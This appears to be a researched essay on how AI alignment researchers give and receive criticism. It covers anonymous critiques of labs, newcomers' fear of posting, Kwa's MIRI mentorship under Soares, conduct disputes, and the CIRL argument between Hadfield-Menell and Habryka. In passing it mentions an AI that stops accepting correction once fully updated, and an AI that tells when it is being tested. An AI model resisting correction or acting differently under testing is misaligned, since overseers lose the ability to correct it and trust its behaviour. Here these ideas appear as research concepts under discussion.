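How much an author's anonymity matters depends on the claim. Anyone with the right training can judge whether Redwood's failure to make its model reliable was predictable, and the Berkeley professor argued about it without needing to know who Omega was. Another commenter disproved Omega's statement that Redwood had received far more than any other nonprofit laboratory funded by Open Philanthropy, since OpenAI was a nonprofit when the foundation gave it $30 million, and Omega amended the passage. But if an anonymous author reports that ten people felt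 pressure to conform, readers have to trust that the ten exist, that they aren't repeating one another's stories and that the author hasn't left out 20 who felt comfortable.

This problem was more pronounced in the Conjecture critique. In *Brief reflections on the Conjecture post and it's reception*, one reader generally supported such critiques but found this one more judgemental about individuals and too invasive of their privacy. The reader didn't think ordinary forum users could settle disputes about how people had treated each other. Another commenter disagreed strongly with both of Omega's critiques but wanted more people to scrutinise organisations, and had been considering a post about their own substantial concerns over Conjecture.

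*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces* accused Omega of mixing facts with gossip and slander. It appealed to a right to face one's accuser and argued that someone acting in bad faith would behave much as Omega had. Its author also used a throwaway account. A commenter observed that if people needed false names even to criticise a pseudonymous account, they must be very afraid of speaking openly, which seemed to justify Omega's use of a pseudonym. The author denied any inconsistency, saying the post accepted anonymity and asked only for some check against abuse.

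The proposed check was a small panel of trusted people from different organisations, who would examine a critic's credentials, funding and biases without publishing the critic's name. Academic journals do something similar when an editor knows who the reviewers are and the author doesn't. Finding such a panel is difficult because funders, board members and researchers in the field share offices and sometimes homes. A critic might reasonably fear telling anyone senior enough for everyone else to trust.

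A lasting pseudonym partly solves this problem, because readers can judge an account by its record without knowing who runs it. Omega corrected errors publicly, logged its edits and revised its advice about working at Conjecture. Someone from Manifund, a funding platform, later asked for Omega's opinion of Apollo Research, a new AI safety organisation that had applied for money.

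## How do newcomers take blunt criticism from senior researchers?

Newcomers often worry that criticizing others will hurt their careers and that their own drafts aren't good enough to post. A pseudonym can help with the first worry but not the second. Newcomers also have to guess how experienced researchers will respond, because they have had few replies so far.

### Why drafts stay unpublished

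An EA Forum user who knew many people with unpublished ideas collected their stories, changing names and details. Only some of these people feared harsh replies. An acquaintance in finance wanted to argue for changing the ethical criteria that influence trillions of dollars of investment, but felt they "had to write a whole scientific thesis just to not be torn apart". Another person dreaded putting a lot of effort into a post that everyone would ignore. A third thought the forum's posts were so strong that a weaker one might do more harm than good. A grantmaker with doubts about very large projects couldn't find the time to write, and someone who worked on nuclear fusion had never thought to write anything down.

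Moderators can restrain harsh commenters, but that won't help someone who reads the site's best posts and concludes that their own don't belong there. One user who commented on the stories felt embarrassed after posting, no matter how people responded. Another, who regularly writes for about 1.3 million readers, found posting on the EA Forum much more intimidating because criticism was more likely there. This writer thought the criticism made ideas more robust, but would never write a post there in a hurry.

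Silence can discourage people too. One user's first post earned 20 karma, and the user doubted they would have tried again if it had earned 3. A newcomer who hadn't realised that posting was a big deal went ahead, and readers liked the post.

A separate EA Forum poll asked people why they were reluctant to write there and drew 20 responses in four days. Every response gave a reason, but only a minority suggested an improvement. The organiser counted "too time-consuming" separately from "lack of time" because it implies a high standard rather than just a busy life. Twenty volunteers are too few to show which reasons are most common, and the people most afraid of the forum may have ignored a poll posted on it.

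Some users defended the high standard. One thought lowering it would make the forum less likely to produce anything new, but worried that keeping it might encourage groupthink. A prolific writer was glad to feel intimidated, because otherwise they would flood the site with ramblings. They suspected that many people with equally good ideas were far too hesitant, so encouraging everybody to post would mostly encourage the wrong people. The writer recommended asking friends for personal advice instead.

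These stories come from EA Forum users in general, few of whom mentioned alignment research or any particular senior figure. They show that newcomers can be afraid to post even when nobody has criticised them.

### Pessimism from a senior figure

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, and Paul Christiano answered with a list of his agreements and disagreements. A mathematics graduate student then commented that they had privately written many of the same objections when Yudkowsky's list appeared. Yudkowsky replied, "Why privately?!" and asked whether people were afraid to disagree with him until Christiano did.

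The student tried to answer with true reasons instead of flattering ones, and ranked them. Turning private notes into a proper post would have taken too much effort. The student was also unknown in the field and feared that readers would see "a self-impressed newcomer with a shallow understanding", which mattered more because they were moving into alignment as a career. They expected someone more established to write a better rebuttal, and posting made them anxious in general. They were also angry enough about Yudkowsky's list that a reply might have sounded worse than they wanted. Finally, perhaps 1 per cent of their hesitation came from having thought of inviting Yudkowsky to give a guest lecture in a course they were going to teach on the kind of decision theory MIRI studies.

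The student was more worried about what readers in general would think of an unknown person who contradicted Yudkowsky than about a harsh reply from him, which is not on this list. Kinder replies from Yudkowsky might not have removed that worry, though his open invitation to disagree probably helped.

Another user thought Yudkowsky had a blind spot about his position as a community leader. As this user described it, Yudkowsky had written a long, angry post to show that other people's attempts were useless at best and that he was tired of having to criticise them. The user thought most people, except a few well-known ones such as Christiano, would conclude that even if they thought they had a solution, "they should just shut up" to avoid adding noise or looking stupid.

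Like the researchers Yudkowsky dismissed in 2021, newcomers have to guess whether such a sweeping judgement covers their own work. Cautious people will tend to assume that it does, and overconfident people that it doesn't, so the judgement may silence people who doubt themselves, whatever the quality of their ideas. A specific criticism, such as "Your proposal fails because the AI can tell when it is being tested", would discourage only the proposal's author, and other readers would learn why the proposal fails.

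One person agreed about the effect on newcomers but had found a way to cope with it. When Yudkowsky's posts set off worries about status, this person treated "everyone's ideas are awful" as one more claim to evaluate. Someone replied that people do care about social dynamics, and that anyone who wants to succeed has to take this into account. This critic added that people who disagreed with Yudkowsky on LessWrong needed better arguments to get a hearing than people who agreed with him. The first person accepted that there were bad incentives and said the technique only helped individuals think for themselves.

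Yudkowsky suspected that anyone able to write such a list but unwilling to publish it expected hostility from other people too. One reader said this happens when a leader makes it normal to condescend to people who ask questions. The reader had decided never to post questions on LessWrong, because even if Yudkowsky ignored them, someone who had learned from his example would not. In a gentler reply, someone suggested that Yudkowsky could greatly reduce the fear but not remove it completely.

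Yudkowsky's manner also attracted some people. One user, a self-described "nobody", would have chosen him first to evaluate a plan for working on AI, because he so obviously wasn't trying to look professional or impressive. They therefore trusted him to recognise a good idea from an unknown person.

Another participant cited a book about avoiding disasters. According to the book, encouraging subordinates to criticise is often not enough, and leaders should schedule regular conversations so that junior people don't have to take the initiative, or bring in an outsider to whom workers may speak more freely. This would address a weakness in declaring Crocker's rules, which leaves the critic to make the first move.

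### A year with a reluctant mentor

Thomas Kwa saw how a senior researcher's reactions affected a junior team during a MIRI project that ran from September 2022 to September 2023. He describes it in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon. Kwa started the project with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and three others joined later. They set out to study the "sharp left turn", the idea that an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations when its good behaviour does not. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director for part of that time, mentored them loosely, talking with them for about four hours a day in one week out of every six. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and nobody else had more than 18 months of research experience.

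Kwa complained that Soares and Yudkowsky made surprising claims about alignment as if they were obvious, without really explaining them. When Soares thought someone had misunderstood or taken a mistaken approach, he became visibly distressed and sad. Kwa believed this "conditioned us to express less disagreement with him". He thought Soares could probably have persuaded him on about a third of their disagreements, but Kwa was too afraid to raise them all because he expected Soares to stop talking to him out of despair.

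Soares's sadness was not an insult, and he may have been unable to hide it, but it still kept information from both of them. Soares lost the chance to persuade Kwa on that third and to find out whether Kwa was right about any of the rest.

On other occasions the team might have benefited from more bluntness. Kwa asked Soares which research he would approve of outside the main project, and they came up with two ideas. Kwa worked on them intermittently for a few months, made little progress, and then learned that Soares had never been very excited about either. Soares remembered expressing doubt from the start. When Kwa asked whether a project might work, Soares recalled, he would answer that he didn't see how, but that Kwa should try it if he thought he would learn something. Barnett also believed the team often lost months on work that Soares didn't consider promising. Soares could have flatly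 predicted in writing that a project would fail, explained why, and left Kwa free to test it.

The project's secrecy rules also made it harder to get outside criticism. Nobody could share Soares's ideas outside the group without his approval, and the junior researchers found it so hard to separate his ideas from their own that they were reluctant to share anything. When Kwa finally discussed the work with an outside researcher, he heard enough objections that he would have left the project earlier had he known them.

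After reading part of the dialogue, Soares wrote that Hebbar had asked him to mentor a group of friends. He had been happy to provide money but reluctant to give much of his own time, so they settled on occasional meetings, which he called a "sad/grudging shot". He thought this explained many of the arrangement's faults, which would otherwise look like careless mistakes.

Kwa felt annoyed or angry about the year but held little resentment towards Soares, who he thought had acted rationally given his views. Kwa was sure the team would not have done better without Soares, because the project's purpose was to learn how Soares thought.

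His colleagues had different experiences. Jeremy Gillen, who joined in May 2023, called his "strongly positive" and said he had learned more in those months than at any other time in his life, but he estimated that communication problems had roughly doubled the project's length. Hebbar was excited about a line of research he would not have found without Soares. Barnett was disappointed with the results and found the conversations uncomfortable, but felt much less confused about alignment than a year earlier.

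Gillen found Soares about as respectful as Kwa, though he described himself as unusually compatible with Soares's style. Hebbar was more comfortable than Kwa with vague, open-ended problems. So the fit between a mentor and a junior researcher seems to matter a lot, and neither can easily judge it in advance.

### Bluntness about ideas and anger at people

The comments on Kwa's account soon turned to Soares's behaviour towards other people. Kwa thought this distracted from the research questions he cared about, so a moderator moved the argument to a separate thread, *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*. Alex Turner was the researcher there who had lost his excitement about MIRI's circle after one overbearing conversation. He was not a newcomer, since he had worked on alignment for years and was mentoring junior researchers.

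Turner talked to Soares alone for about an hour and a half in July 2022 and described the experience as "bulldozing". He would have given up 10 per cent of his liquid savings to erase the conversation and its effects. He had admired Soares, which made it worse. Turner said the problem was mainly "aggression and meanness" rather than criticism. According to Turner's notes, Soares kept saying he had not yet ruled out some unflattering explanation of how Turner was reasoning. Soares told him that politer statements weren't getting the point across.

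Soares did not dispute that the conversation had gone badly. He thought an onlooker would have seen him flustered and frustrated, with a raised voice, "being mean in various of his replies". He had already apologised to Turner for not warning him. But he denied that he was breaking the community's norms. He thought people bring different norms to a conversation, and that each side had broken rules the other considered basic. As the senior person, he accepted more of the responsibility for making things go well, so he apologised instead of complaining. He invited readers to tell him if he was wrong about the norms, and Turner called his position "preposterous".

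Soares also distinguished the frustration he had felt with Turner from the despair he had felt with Kwa's team. He remembered speaking quietly to the team and struggling for words, as if he didn't expect any of it to help, but he could not recall losing his temper with them. He took this as evidence that he had improved. He tried to avoid conversations he thought were hopeless, and was willing to try other people's ways of talking. He doubted that anyone had worked out how to discuss research while visibly having no hope for it. Another participant replied that academics often think a colleague's work is hopeless and manage to say so respectfully.

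One user invented an exchange to show how easily a junior researcher can feel dismissed even when nobody has been abusive. Tam proposes an idea, and Newt points out a flaw that he says is part of a general problem. Tam patches that flaw. Newt answers that they could go on like this for several rounds, with each patch making the underlying problem harder to see, and asks Tam to skip ahead and think about the general problem. The user thought Newt could have been more gracious but had broken no norm. Tam does learn something useful from Newt's impatience, that patches of this kind won't work. Turner was asking for less than graciousness, only that people not be "overtly rude and aggressive without consent", and that they lose standing if they were.

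The clearest evidence that the dispute went beyond blunt research criticism came from Kurt Brown, an office contractor who ran errands and ordered lunches at MIRI in 2017 and 2018. Brown wrote that Soares was "mean and scary" towards operations staff, not just too blunt in mathematical arguments. One of Brown's tasks was to inflate Soares's bicycle tyres, and he had trouble with the pump. After a tyre went flat on the road, Brown tried to raise the problem, but Soares snapped "Learn!" and walked out.

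Soares said Brown's stories sounded accurate and apologised for the distress he had caused. He explained that the operations team had been inviting small requests, that he had repeatedly been told jobs would be done when they weren't, and that a tyre had just burst during his commute. By his own standards, he said, he should have gently told Brown that he couldn't talk and that Brown should ask his manager. He did not recall wanting Brown to leave, and thought no less of him. Brown disputed some of the details and was uneasy that onlookers would judge Soares by his calm replies instead of his conduct at the time.

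Brown's account changed the mind of at least one reader, who had assumed that people were just being sensitive about confrontational arguments. A person can defend a harsh remark about a proof as the quickest way to expose an error, but that defense doesn't apply to an outburst over a bicycle pump, which teaches nobody anything about alignment.

Jacob Steinhardt, who had managed many researchers, judged the behaviour Kwa and Brown described far outside what he would accept, even by the standards of difficult computer-science professors, though he admitted knowing little about MIRI from the inside. He argued that leaders whom people are afraid to cross get less useful feedback, which fits what Kwa had said about hiding disagreements. Steinhardt wanted Soares to bear the consequences himself. For example, if Soares yelled at staff members, they would stop doing errands for him until he apologised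 and credibly promised to improve. Brown had said that Soares did not exactly yell.

Barnett agreed with Steinhardt that the research meetings often hadn't felt safe. A confused question could set off a long rant that made the questioner feel stupid for asking. He accepted that many of the questions had been confused, but thought Soares could have given basically the same feedback less hurtfully. He found Soares kind and often fun when they talked about anything other than alignment. Turner noted that a fair share of the current and former MIRI staff he had spoken to had no real trouble with Soares.

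### A handbook for talking to one person

Soares had tried to make his manner easier to deal with by writing a handbook on his own communication culture. LessWrong's page on *Communication Cultures* defines the term as a group's norms, expectations and assumptions around communication, and warns that people from different cultures will clash. The handbook listed requests that people could make during a conversation, such as switching to another style, and 12 ways in which talking to him could go wrong, including frustration, condescension, lashing out and tunnel vision.

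Some readers in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience* were impressed by Soares's handbook, and one thought it showed ten times the effort a typical difficult person would make. Another wondered whether Soares's standing had let him write it instead of changing his behaviour. Turner said it didn't capture what talking to Soares was like. A reader who had found it endearing suggested a shorter version with examples of his best and worst conversations, and counts of the people who had benefited or been badly hurt.

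The handbook also reached the team late. Soares was still drafting it in November 2022, when a friend of his shared part of it with Kwa, and didn't finish it until February 2023. He reported that nobody used the requests it offered. The conversations went better when he noticed his own frustration and suggested a change. A friend had the idea of lying on the floor, which worked better than switching styles. Soares also offered to wear a funny hat.

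Nobody made the requests, understandably, because a junior researcher would have had to interrupt an upset mentor and tell him to talk differently, and Barnett found it hard to get a word in at all. Soares could lie on the floor without being asked. A mentor who wants such a handbook to work could stop every half hour and ask whether to change anything, so that the junior person only has to answer.

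### Does a warning amount to consent?

After their conversation in July 2022, Turner emailed Soares to say that he hadn't consented to being treated like that. Soares replied that he should give his warnings to anyone who wanted to discuss alignment with him, and called this "obvious in hindsight". Turner took the reply as a commitment, but Soares had meant it as a sensible thing to try. Soares said he did warn the next person.

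Soares probably warned Hebbar. He remembered taking Hebbar aside to explain why working together might be unpleasant, and Hebbar, who only vaguely remembered this, trusted his account. Soares did not warn the people Hebbar hired because he assumed Hebbar would, and he later called it silly not to have checked. Barnett became fully aware of the difficulty in December 2022, when the team first met in person. By the time Gillen arrived, the others could tell him about it.

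Turner considered the lack of warning the most urgent problem, because people have a right not to have large, unexpected burdens imposed on them. Brown felt the same. He would have turned down the job if someone had told him what to expect, and he later apologised to his replacement for not warning him properly. He wasn't asking Soares to change his personality, and he thought MIRI might reasonably put up with a prickly researcher.

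Soares doubted that warnings did much. He didn't believe that two people at a whiteboard who asked his opinion as he walked past would refuse it after hearing that he might get frustrated. Another user objected that the demand for warnings was one-sided, arguing that if combative people have to announce that they may hurt others' feelings, people who police tone should have to announce that they may silence others. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a junior researcher who objects to a mentor's tone can rarely silence the mentor.

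Someone who declares Crocker's rules chooses when to do so and usually needs nothing from the critic. A mentor who warns a junior researcher about his outbursts, by contrast, treats the researcher's decision to stay as agreement, but staying may show only that the mentor is hard to replace. Suppose, using invented figures, that the researcher values a year with the mentor at 10 points and subtracts 4 for the expected outbursts, leaving 6. The researcher will accept if the best alternative is worth 3 but refuse if another mentor offers a year worth 8, even though the first mentor's behaviour and the researcher's dislike of it are the same in both cases.

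Kwa's team had no such alternative, because they had joined to learn how Soares thought. Barnett doubted that a warning would have changed anyone's decision, and he would still have joined himself. But he wished he had known earlier what he learned afterwards, so that the team could have prepared and agreed on how to talk. A warning can therefore help even people who would accept anyway. It helps people with other options more, such as Brown, who insisted that nobody had forced him to work at MIRI and considered his leaving an example of the labour market working properly.

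Even a detailed warning may not give people enough information. Barnett wrote that it was hard to see how bad the conversations could be "until you're in it". Turner added that many people, himself included, don't reliably leave a conversation when it starts to feel bad. Consent given at the start is weak in those circumstances, and its value depends largely on whether the junior person can withdraw it later without losing their salary, project or a reference.

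MIRI took this into account in its later plan. Lisa Thiergart, its new research manager, announced in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience* that Soares was not managing anyone and that new researchers would report to her. If he wanted to manage researchers again, they would first read accounts like Brown's, talk to people who had worked with him and see the handbook. They would then have a trial period, when they might be able to change managers or rely on a severance agreement. Thiergart wrote that Soares's exceptional skills did not excuse his behaviour and that he cared deeply about his colleagues. She was unsure how well one proposed step, a therapist-led conversation about communication, would work.

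A new researcher with another manager and a severance agreement would have much less to lose than Kwa's team by refusing to work with Soares or by stopping. Agreeing to work with him would therefore be closer to the free choice that Crocker's rules assume. But agreeing to work with someone known to lose his temper doesn't mean giving up the right to complain when he does.

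## How do established and outside researchers take criticism from the forums?

Many established researchers stay off the forums and talk to colleagues they already know, an option Kwa's team lacked. Wei Dai (2019) met many alignment researchers at a retreat and reported in *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* that the vast majority never posted or commented on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, or did so much less than Dai would have liked.

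Dai, a computer engineer and longtime LessWrong user, had no chance to ask them why, so the post offers guesses. The first is criticism that "feels overly harsh" or is otherwise unpleasant. The post also lists downvotes, silence, slow replies and the sense of losing a debate when the other person gets more votes. Dai later added leaving a public record of being wrong. Dai also saw that a forum can't filter people by quality alone, because one unpleasant enough to deter weak writers who don't mind criticism will also deter some strong writers who do.

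### What the researchers said

No one who replied gave harsh wording as a main reason for staying away. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, gave the fullest answer. He felt that most of the audience held a view of AI safety that he didn't share. He first called it "the MIRI viewpoint", then decided this was inaccurate and renamed it viewpoint X.

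Shah associated viewpoint X with a strong focus on extremely intelligent systems and on utility functions, which describe an agent's goals as numbers to maximise. People who held it also wanted a logical chain from every idea to a full solution, and cared more about exactness than about tolerating errors. He thought much of this was reasonable in moderation. But if someone who insisted on exactness and explicit utility functions left a critical comment, he expected it to be of little use and knew he would feel obliged to answer it anyway.

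He had some evidence that his view was rare on the Alignment Forum. He judged that all of the last 20 or so posts there, excluding newsletters and a retrospective, came from viewpoint X. He had also written a long series on teaching AI systems human values. The first two chapters were meant to prepare readers with that viewpoint for the third, where he set out what he actually believed. Readers upvoted the third chapter less, but fewer people may have read that far, so the votes are weaker evidence than the count of posts.

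One person got more value per minute from talking face to face, and avoided writing quick comments because readers judge a hasty mistake more harshly in writing than in conversation. Another didn't want karma to pull their research taste towards the site's average, which they didn't think was very good. This person also disliked how the Alignment Forum's restricted membership and special scores made it hard not to think about status, and compared such measures to herding elephants with small electric jolts.

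Several users complained about criticism that missed the point. One imagined trying to discuss how a particular shade of green affects an object and being told by a critic that green doesn't exist. Ignoring the critic may lead bystanders to assume there is no good answer, but replying can mislead them too. Another user had noticed that when he answered an objection to a claim he hadn't made, people might conclude that he had implied it.

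The user with the green example minded criticism much less when the critic began by saying that the comment was "not related to your main point". This is polite, and it also helps other readers see that the main point still stands.

These replies don't show that harshness is unimportant. They came from people willing to comment publicly on LessWrong, and researchers driven away by harsh comments were the least likely to do that. It is also easier to admit to being busy than to being hurt. Dai suggested that the LessWrong team survey researchers, which would have reached some of those who didn't reply.

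### Private talk and a public summary

Shah and Alex Turner had recently disagreed under a post about impact measures, which are meant to stop an AI system from causing large side effects. They switched to private messages, and Shah estimated that they came to understand each other about five times faster than they would have through long comments.

When someone asked what had made the difference, he mainly credited the speed of the replies, which let the two check that they agreed on one point before moving to the next. Privacy and the small chat window helped somewhat. In a comment he felt he had to justify everything in some depth, but in the chat he could make bare assertions and explain only those that Turner disputed. He said the lack of interruptions from other people made no difference.

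The factor of five is an impression, since nobody timed the alternative. It compares two ways of talking, unlike Habryka's guess that answering a critical comment takes five times as long as writing it.

The disadvantage of the chat is that nobody else learns anything from it. Shah called it "uniquely bad" for newcomers and wasn't sure that he would understand it himself two months later, so he posted a summary afterwards. Suppose the comments would have taken the pair ten hours and the chat took two. A three-hour summary would still have saved them half the time and left readers something clearer than a long argument, but an eight-hour one would have saved no time.

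Dai wanted people to publish their chats, partly so that others could catch errors that both participants were making. A summary is worse for this because it gives what the two agreed on but not how they got there. Dai proposed software that would let two people talk in real time, publish the conversation as a single item and split the votes equally, so that neither could score lower than the other. LessWrong later added a dialogue format, which some readers thought was a great feature and others found mostly dull.

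Another suggestion was to hire a secretary to take notes at researchers' conversations, so that the researchers could blame the secretary if something turned out to be foolish. One reply passed on the objection that anyone who could summarise the conversations well would soon have more important work to do. The joke about blame suggests that some researchers stay silent because they don't want to be wrong in writing, even if people would correct them kindly.

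### The paper that was not a solution

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now a professor at MIT, also complained mainly about criticism that misses the point. As a graduate student at CHAI, he had developed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) with the centre's leader, Stuart Russell, and others. They published it in 2016.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer tells a machine what to maximise. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a person and a robot share a goal, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to work it out from what the person says and does, so it has a reason to watch, ask questions and accept correction.

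A related paper on off-switches shows why uncertainty might make a robot safer. Imagine a robot that is tidying a desk and finds a pile of papers. It thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that throwing them out is worth 10 points to the owner, and a 40 per cent chance that it costs the owner 10. If it acts without asking, the average result is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it waits and lets the owner switch it off, the owner will stop it only when the papers matter, so the average is

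0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does better by waiting. If it were already certain what the owner wanted, it would gain nothing by waiting. The example assumes that the owner never makes a mistake and that waiting has no downside.

People around MIRI raised an objection they call the problem of fully updated deference. A very capable AI might learn everything it could about what people want, and after that it would have no reason to let them correct it. If it had learned the wrong thing, it would still be unwilling to stop.

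Hadfield-Menell agreed that this was a problem. He said he had never believed that CIRL solved alignment, and had meant it as a language for precisely describing a class of alignment problems and comparing proposals. By his account, people from LessWrong kept coming to his laboratory and finding him at workshops and conferences for ten years to convince him that it wasn't a solution, and very few believed him when he said he agreed.

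He described all this on Twitter over several days, probably in 2025. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, wrote during the exchange that LessWrong had improved in the roughly two years since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Much of the argument is therefore about unrecorded conversations from many years earlier.

### Habryka's reply and Chan's testimony

Hadfield-Menell first told a story about an economist who posted a paper on LessWrong and gave up on alignment after the response. He wouldn't identify the economist, and Habryka guessed that the story largely misrepresented what had happened. Hadfield-Menell then turned to CIRL, an example he could discuss in detail.

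Habryka found the claim that the community had dismissed CIRL absurd. LessWrong had more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about it, and he had spent over 50 hours on the subject and read the paper more than five times. If anything, he thought CIRL had received too much attention. He said people were mostly answering Russell, the better-known author, who had promoted CIRL in talks and a popular book as if it solved large parts of the problem. Habryka also searched the site and found no comment in which Hadfield-Menell explained what he had meant.

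The number of posts shows that people were interested, but a hundred posts could all repeat the same misreading. Habryka's last point is stronger, because readers can't take account of an explanation the author has given only in person.

Hadfield-Menell replied that he had probably spent as long explaining CIRL to people from LessWrong as Habryka had spent studying it. He had chosen not to post because he expected to be treated badly. He cited as an example a comment by Yudkowsky that began, "Just to state the reigning orthodoxy among the Wise".

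Yudkowsky had written that comment under a post co-written by the researcher Jan Kulveit. Kulveit thought it failed to consider what would follow if the post's premise were true. Habryka disliked its tone but thought its argument made sense. Kulveit also said the comment's score on the Alignment Forum had been 1, which he took to mean that experienced users had voted it down. The score rose after the Twitter argument drew attention to the comment. An outsider who saw only the comment could easily have mistaken it for the site's official view, though many regular users may have disliked it too.

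Lawrence Chan, who had also been a doctoral student at CHAI, partly supported both men. Hadfield-Menell had explained his view to Chan several times, starting in about 2017, and Chan thought it was the straightforward reading of the paper. Chan guessed that the typical LessWrong commenter had never read it, and he thought MIRI had been uncharitable. Many people at CHAI disagreed with Russell as well. In an informal survey there, two-thirds sided more with Yudkowsky than with Russell in a debate between them.

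But Chan also thought that CHAI, apart from Hadfield-Menell and Shah, hadn't tried very hard to communicate. Academic reviewers and some of CHAI's own researchers had treated CIRL as an algorithm rather than a framework, and Chan called the rate at which reviewers understood the distinction "embarrassingly low". Reviewers had harshly criticized one paper because they expected a method and it offered a framework. This contradicts Hadfield-Menell's claim that other academics easily understood the idea.

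Chan thought that someone could have helped a great deal by spending about 25 hours using CIRL to analyse the alignment proposals that LessWrong readers already cared about, so that they could see what it was for. Hadfield-Menell thought he had spent about twice that long explaining it in person. The analysis might not have been enough, though, because Shah had already written on the Alignment Forum that CIRL was "not meant to be a blueprint", and people went on arguing as if it were.

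### Judging a paper by itself

The two men also disagreed about what a critic should read. Hadfield-Menell said that researchers in his part of computer science treat a published paper as a fixed unit and judge it by its claims and evidence, usually without the reviewers knowing who wrote it. In his view, if a company's publicists announce that a method solves alignment, critics should attack the announcement and still consider the method fairly.

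Habryka wanted to use everything he could find, including talks, books, tweets and the opinions of coauthors. He imagined someone publishing a paper about a self-driving algorithm and then a blog post saying that companies should put it into cars. Readers would naturally ask whether the algorithm was safe on real roads. Hadfield-Menell answered that readers should blame the blog post for misapplying the paper.

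Readers can check a theorem from the paper itself, but to judge whether people should spend years on an approach, they also need to know what its supporters think it can do. Members of a forum that compares research agendas have good reason to consider those views. But a critic who is responding to Russell's claims shouldn't attribute them to Hadfield-Menell.

Hadfield-Menell's standard would not have removed the confusion. Habryka pointed out that the CIRL paper didn't state the use its author now recommended, so readers could learn about it only from the later explanations. But Habryka's explanation didn't cover every misreading. Hadfield-Menell cited a 2018 workshop paper by Ryan Carey, which he thought implied that one of his own earlier papers had ignored the case of a robot with a mistaken model of what people want. The earlier paper had studied that case. Carey was responding to research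 papers, not Russell's speeches.

The two also disagreed about which system is more welcoming. Habryka noted that anyone can post on LessWrong, whereas an outsider who submits to a journal may wait six months for a confused rejection. Esben Kran, who also took part, replied that machine-learning conferences send detailed reviews within about a month. Hadfield-Menell valued a known standard for publication and feared that LessWrong's standard was whether Yudkowsky would like the work. He also wanted the site to reward dull follow-up studies instead of further grand theories.

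An open forum can disappoint researchers without anyone being rude to them. Michael Cohen had designed an AI agent with a proof that it would treat human extinction as the worst possible outcome. The design was impractical, and Cohen was frustrated that LessWrong users seemed so uninterested in whether anyone could fix that. He suspected they didn't want a reason to be more hopeful. Habryka thought Cohen's paper was just very hard to read, and said equally dense papers with gloomier conclusions got little attention too.

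### Kinder wording or a more accurate reading?

Hadfield-Menell said that the people who engaged with him were "typically wonderful", so harshness can't explain most of his frustration. A visitor could have said this to him very kindly:

> I admire this paper, but I don't think uncertainty about goals is enough to solve alignment.

He would still have had to explain, yet again, that he had never said it was. A blunter critic who had read the work properly might have told him something more useful:

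> You show that an uncertain robot has a reason to wait. You don't show how to keep it uncertain once it has learned a lot, and I doubt that anyone can. I wouldn't work on this.

Critch had often met the same misreading. When an author writes that something would help make AI safe, or is necessary for safety, someone almost always replies that it isn't sufficient. He advised beginning every post with a warning that the idea won't save the world by itself, and guessed that this would prevent three-quarters of those replies. He found the misreading slightly sad on a site devoted to logic, but forgivable given the stakes.

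Kinder wording would have mattered more at two other moments. One was before Hadfield-Menell had posted anything, when comments like Yudkowsky's convinced him that it wasn't worth trying. The other was during the Twitter exchange, when Habryka suspected him of arguing in bad faith. Hadfield-Menell said that Habryka could instead have answered his first message by saying he was sorry and asking what would make things better.

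By the third day Hadfield-Menell and Habryka were accusing each other of misrepresentation. Hadfield-Menell summarised Habryka as saying that it was good for LessWrong to misread his work deliberately. Habryka had said only that people were right to respond to Russell. Shimi had apologised to Yudkowsky after a similar misreading.

Habryka then spent more than an hour writing a conciliatory summary. He said that talking with Daniel Filan, another former CHAI student, the night before had helped him see what Hadfield-Menell was trying to do. He agreed that this version of CIRL had received little attention, and thought that was sad. But his first point was that Hadfield-Menell had overstated how far academics follow their own rules. Hadfield-Menell had tried to limit his remarks to his own field, so he said he wouldn't read past that point. Habryka told him that he seemed "like a dick".

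Hadfield-Menell might have kept reading if the criticism had been more polite, or if it had opened with the concession. Habryka had reached that concession through a private conversation, much as Shah and Turner had resolved their disagreement. During the quarrel, however, Habryka argued that private discussions often go badly.

Hadfield-Menell was blunt too. A user said that Russell's work didn't seem to do much to reduce the risk from AI. Hadfield-Menell asked what the user disliked about it and offered to answer questions. The user answered that the CIRL paper was probably about average for its time and that they wouldn't fund more work like it, partly because companies don't train today's leading models that way. Hadfield-Menell replied, "I don't think you're a serious person." He said that in his community anyone who disparages a colleague's work to their face should bring at least one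 or two interesting questions about it. Habryka thought the user had been perfectly respectful. The user later apologised for sounding dismissive. What counted as an honest opinion on the forum was, by Hadfield-Menell's standards, a judgement made without doing the reading.

### Criticism of a whole direction

Even accurate criticism can be hard to bear if it concerns a researcher's whole direction. In a personal essay in 2020, Buck Shlegeris, who later helped found Redwood Research, imagined receiving an email in which someone he deeply admired had listed the biggest mistakes he was making. He thought he would put off opening it, for fear that it would crush him and leave him unable to work. When he tried to make such a list himself, he flinched from the question. He was also less able to ask whether he was working on the most important problem.

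Shlegeris suggested that people build their identity on being good at certain things. Someone may cheerfully accept criticism of their writing and manners because they are sure of their mathematics. Criticism of their mathematics can hurt them much more, and the critic has no easy way of knowing this beforehand. Shlegeris suspected that other people could tell when he was feeling fragile and correctly decided not to criticise him.

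He didn't conclude that critics should always be gentle, because much of the most helpful criticism he had received came from people who were being somewhat unfair. Annoyed people look harder for mistakes and speak more frankly about them. He also doubted that praising openness to criticism as a great virtue helps, since people may respond by becoming very good at not hearing criticism. That is a problem for Crocker's rules, which ask people to promise openness before anyone knows which criticisms will hurt them.

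Shlegeris suggested that researchers list the 20 mistakes they are most likely to be making and let people anonymously tick the ones they see. Critics can then see that the researcher sincerely wants criticism and which subjects are safe to raise. However, a researcher who flinches from asking whether their agenda is worthwhile will probably leave that question off the list. Shlegeris said he was not confident in these thoughts, which describe one person's experience.

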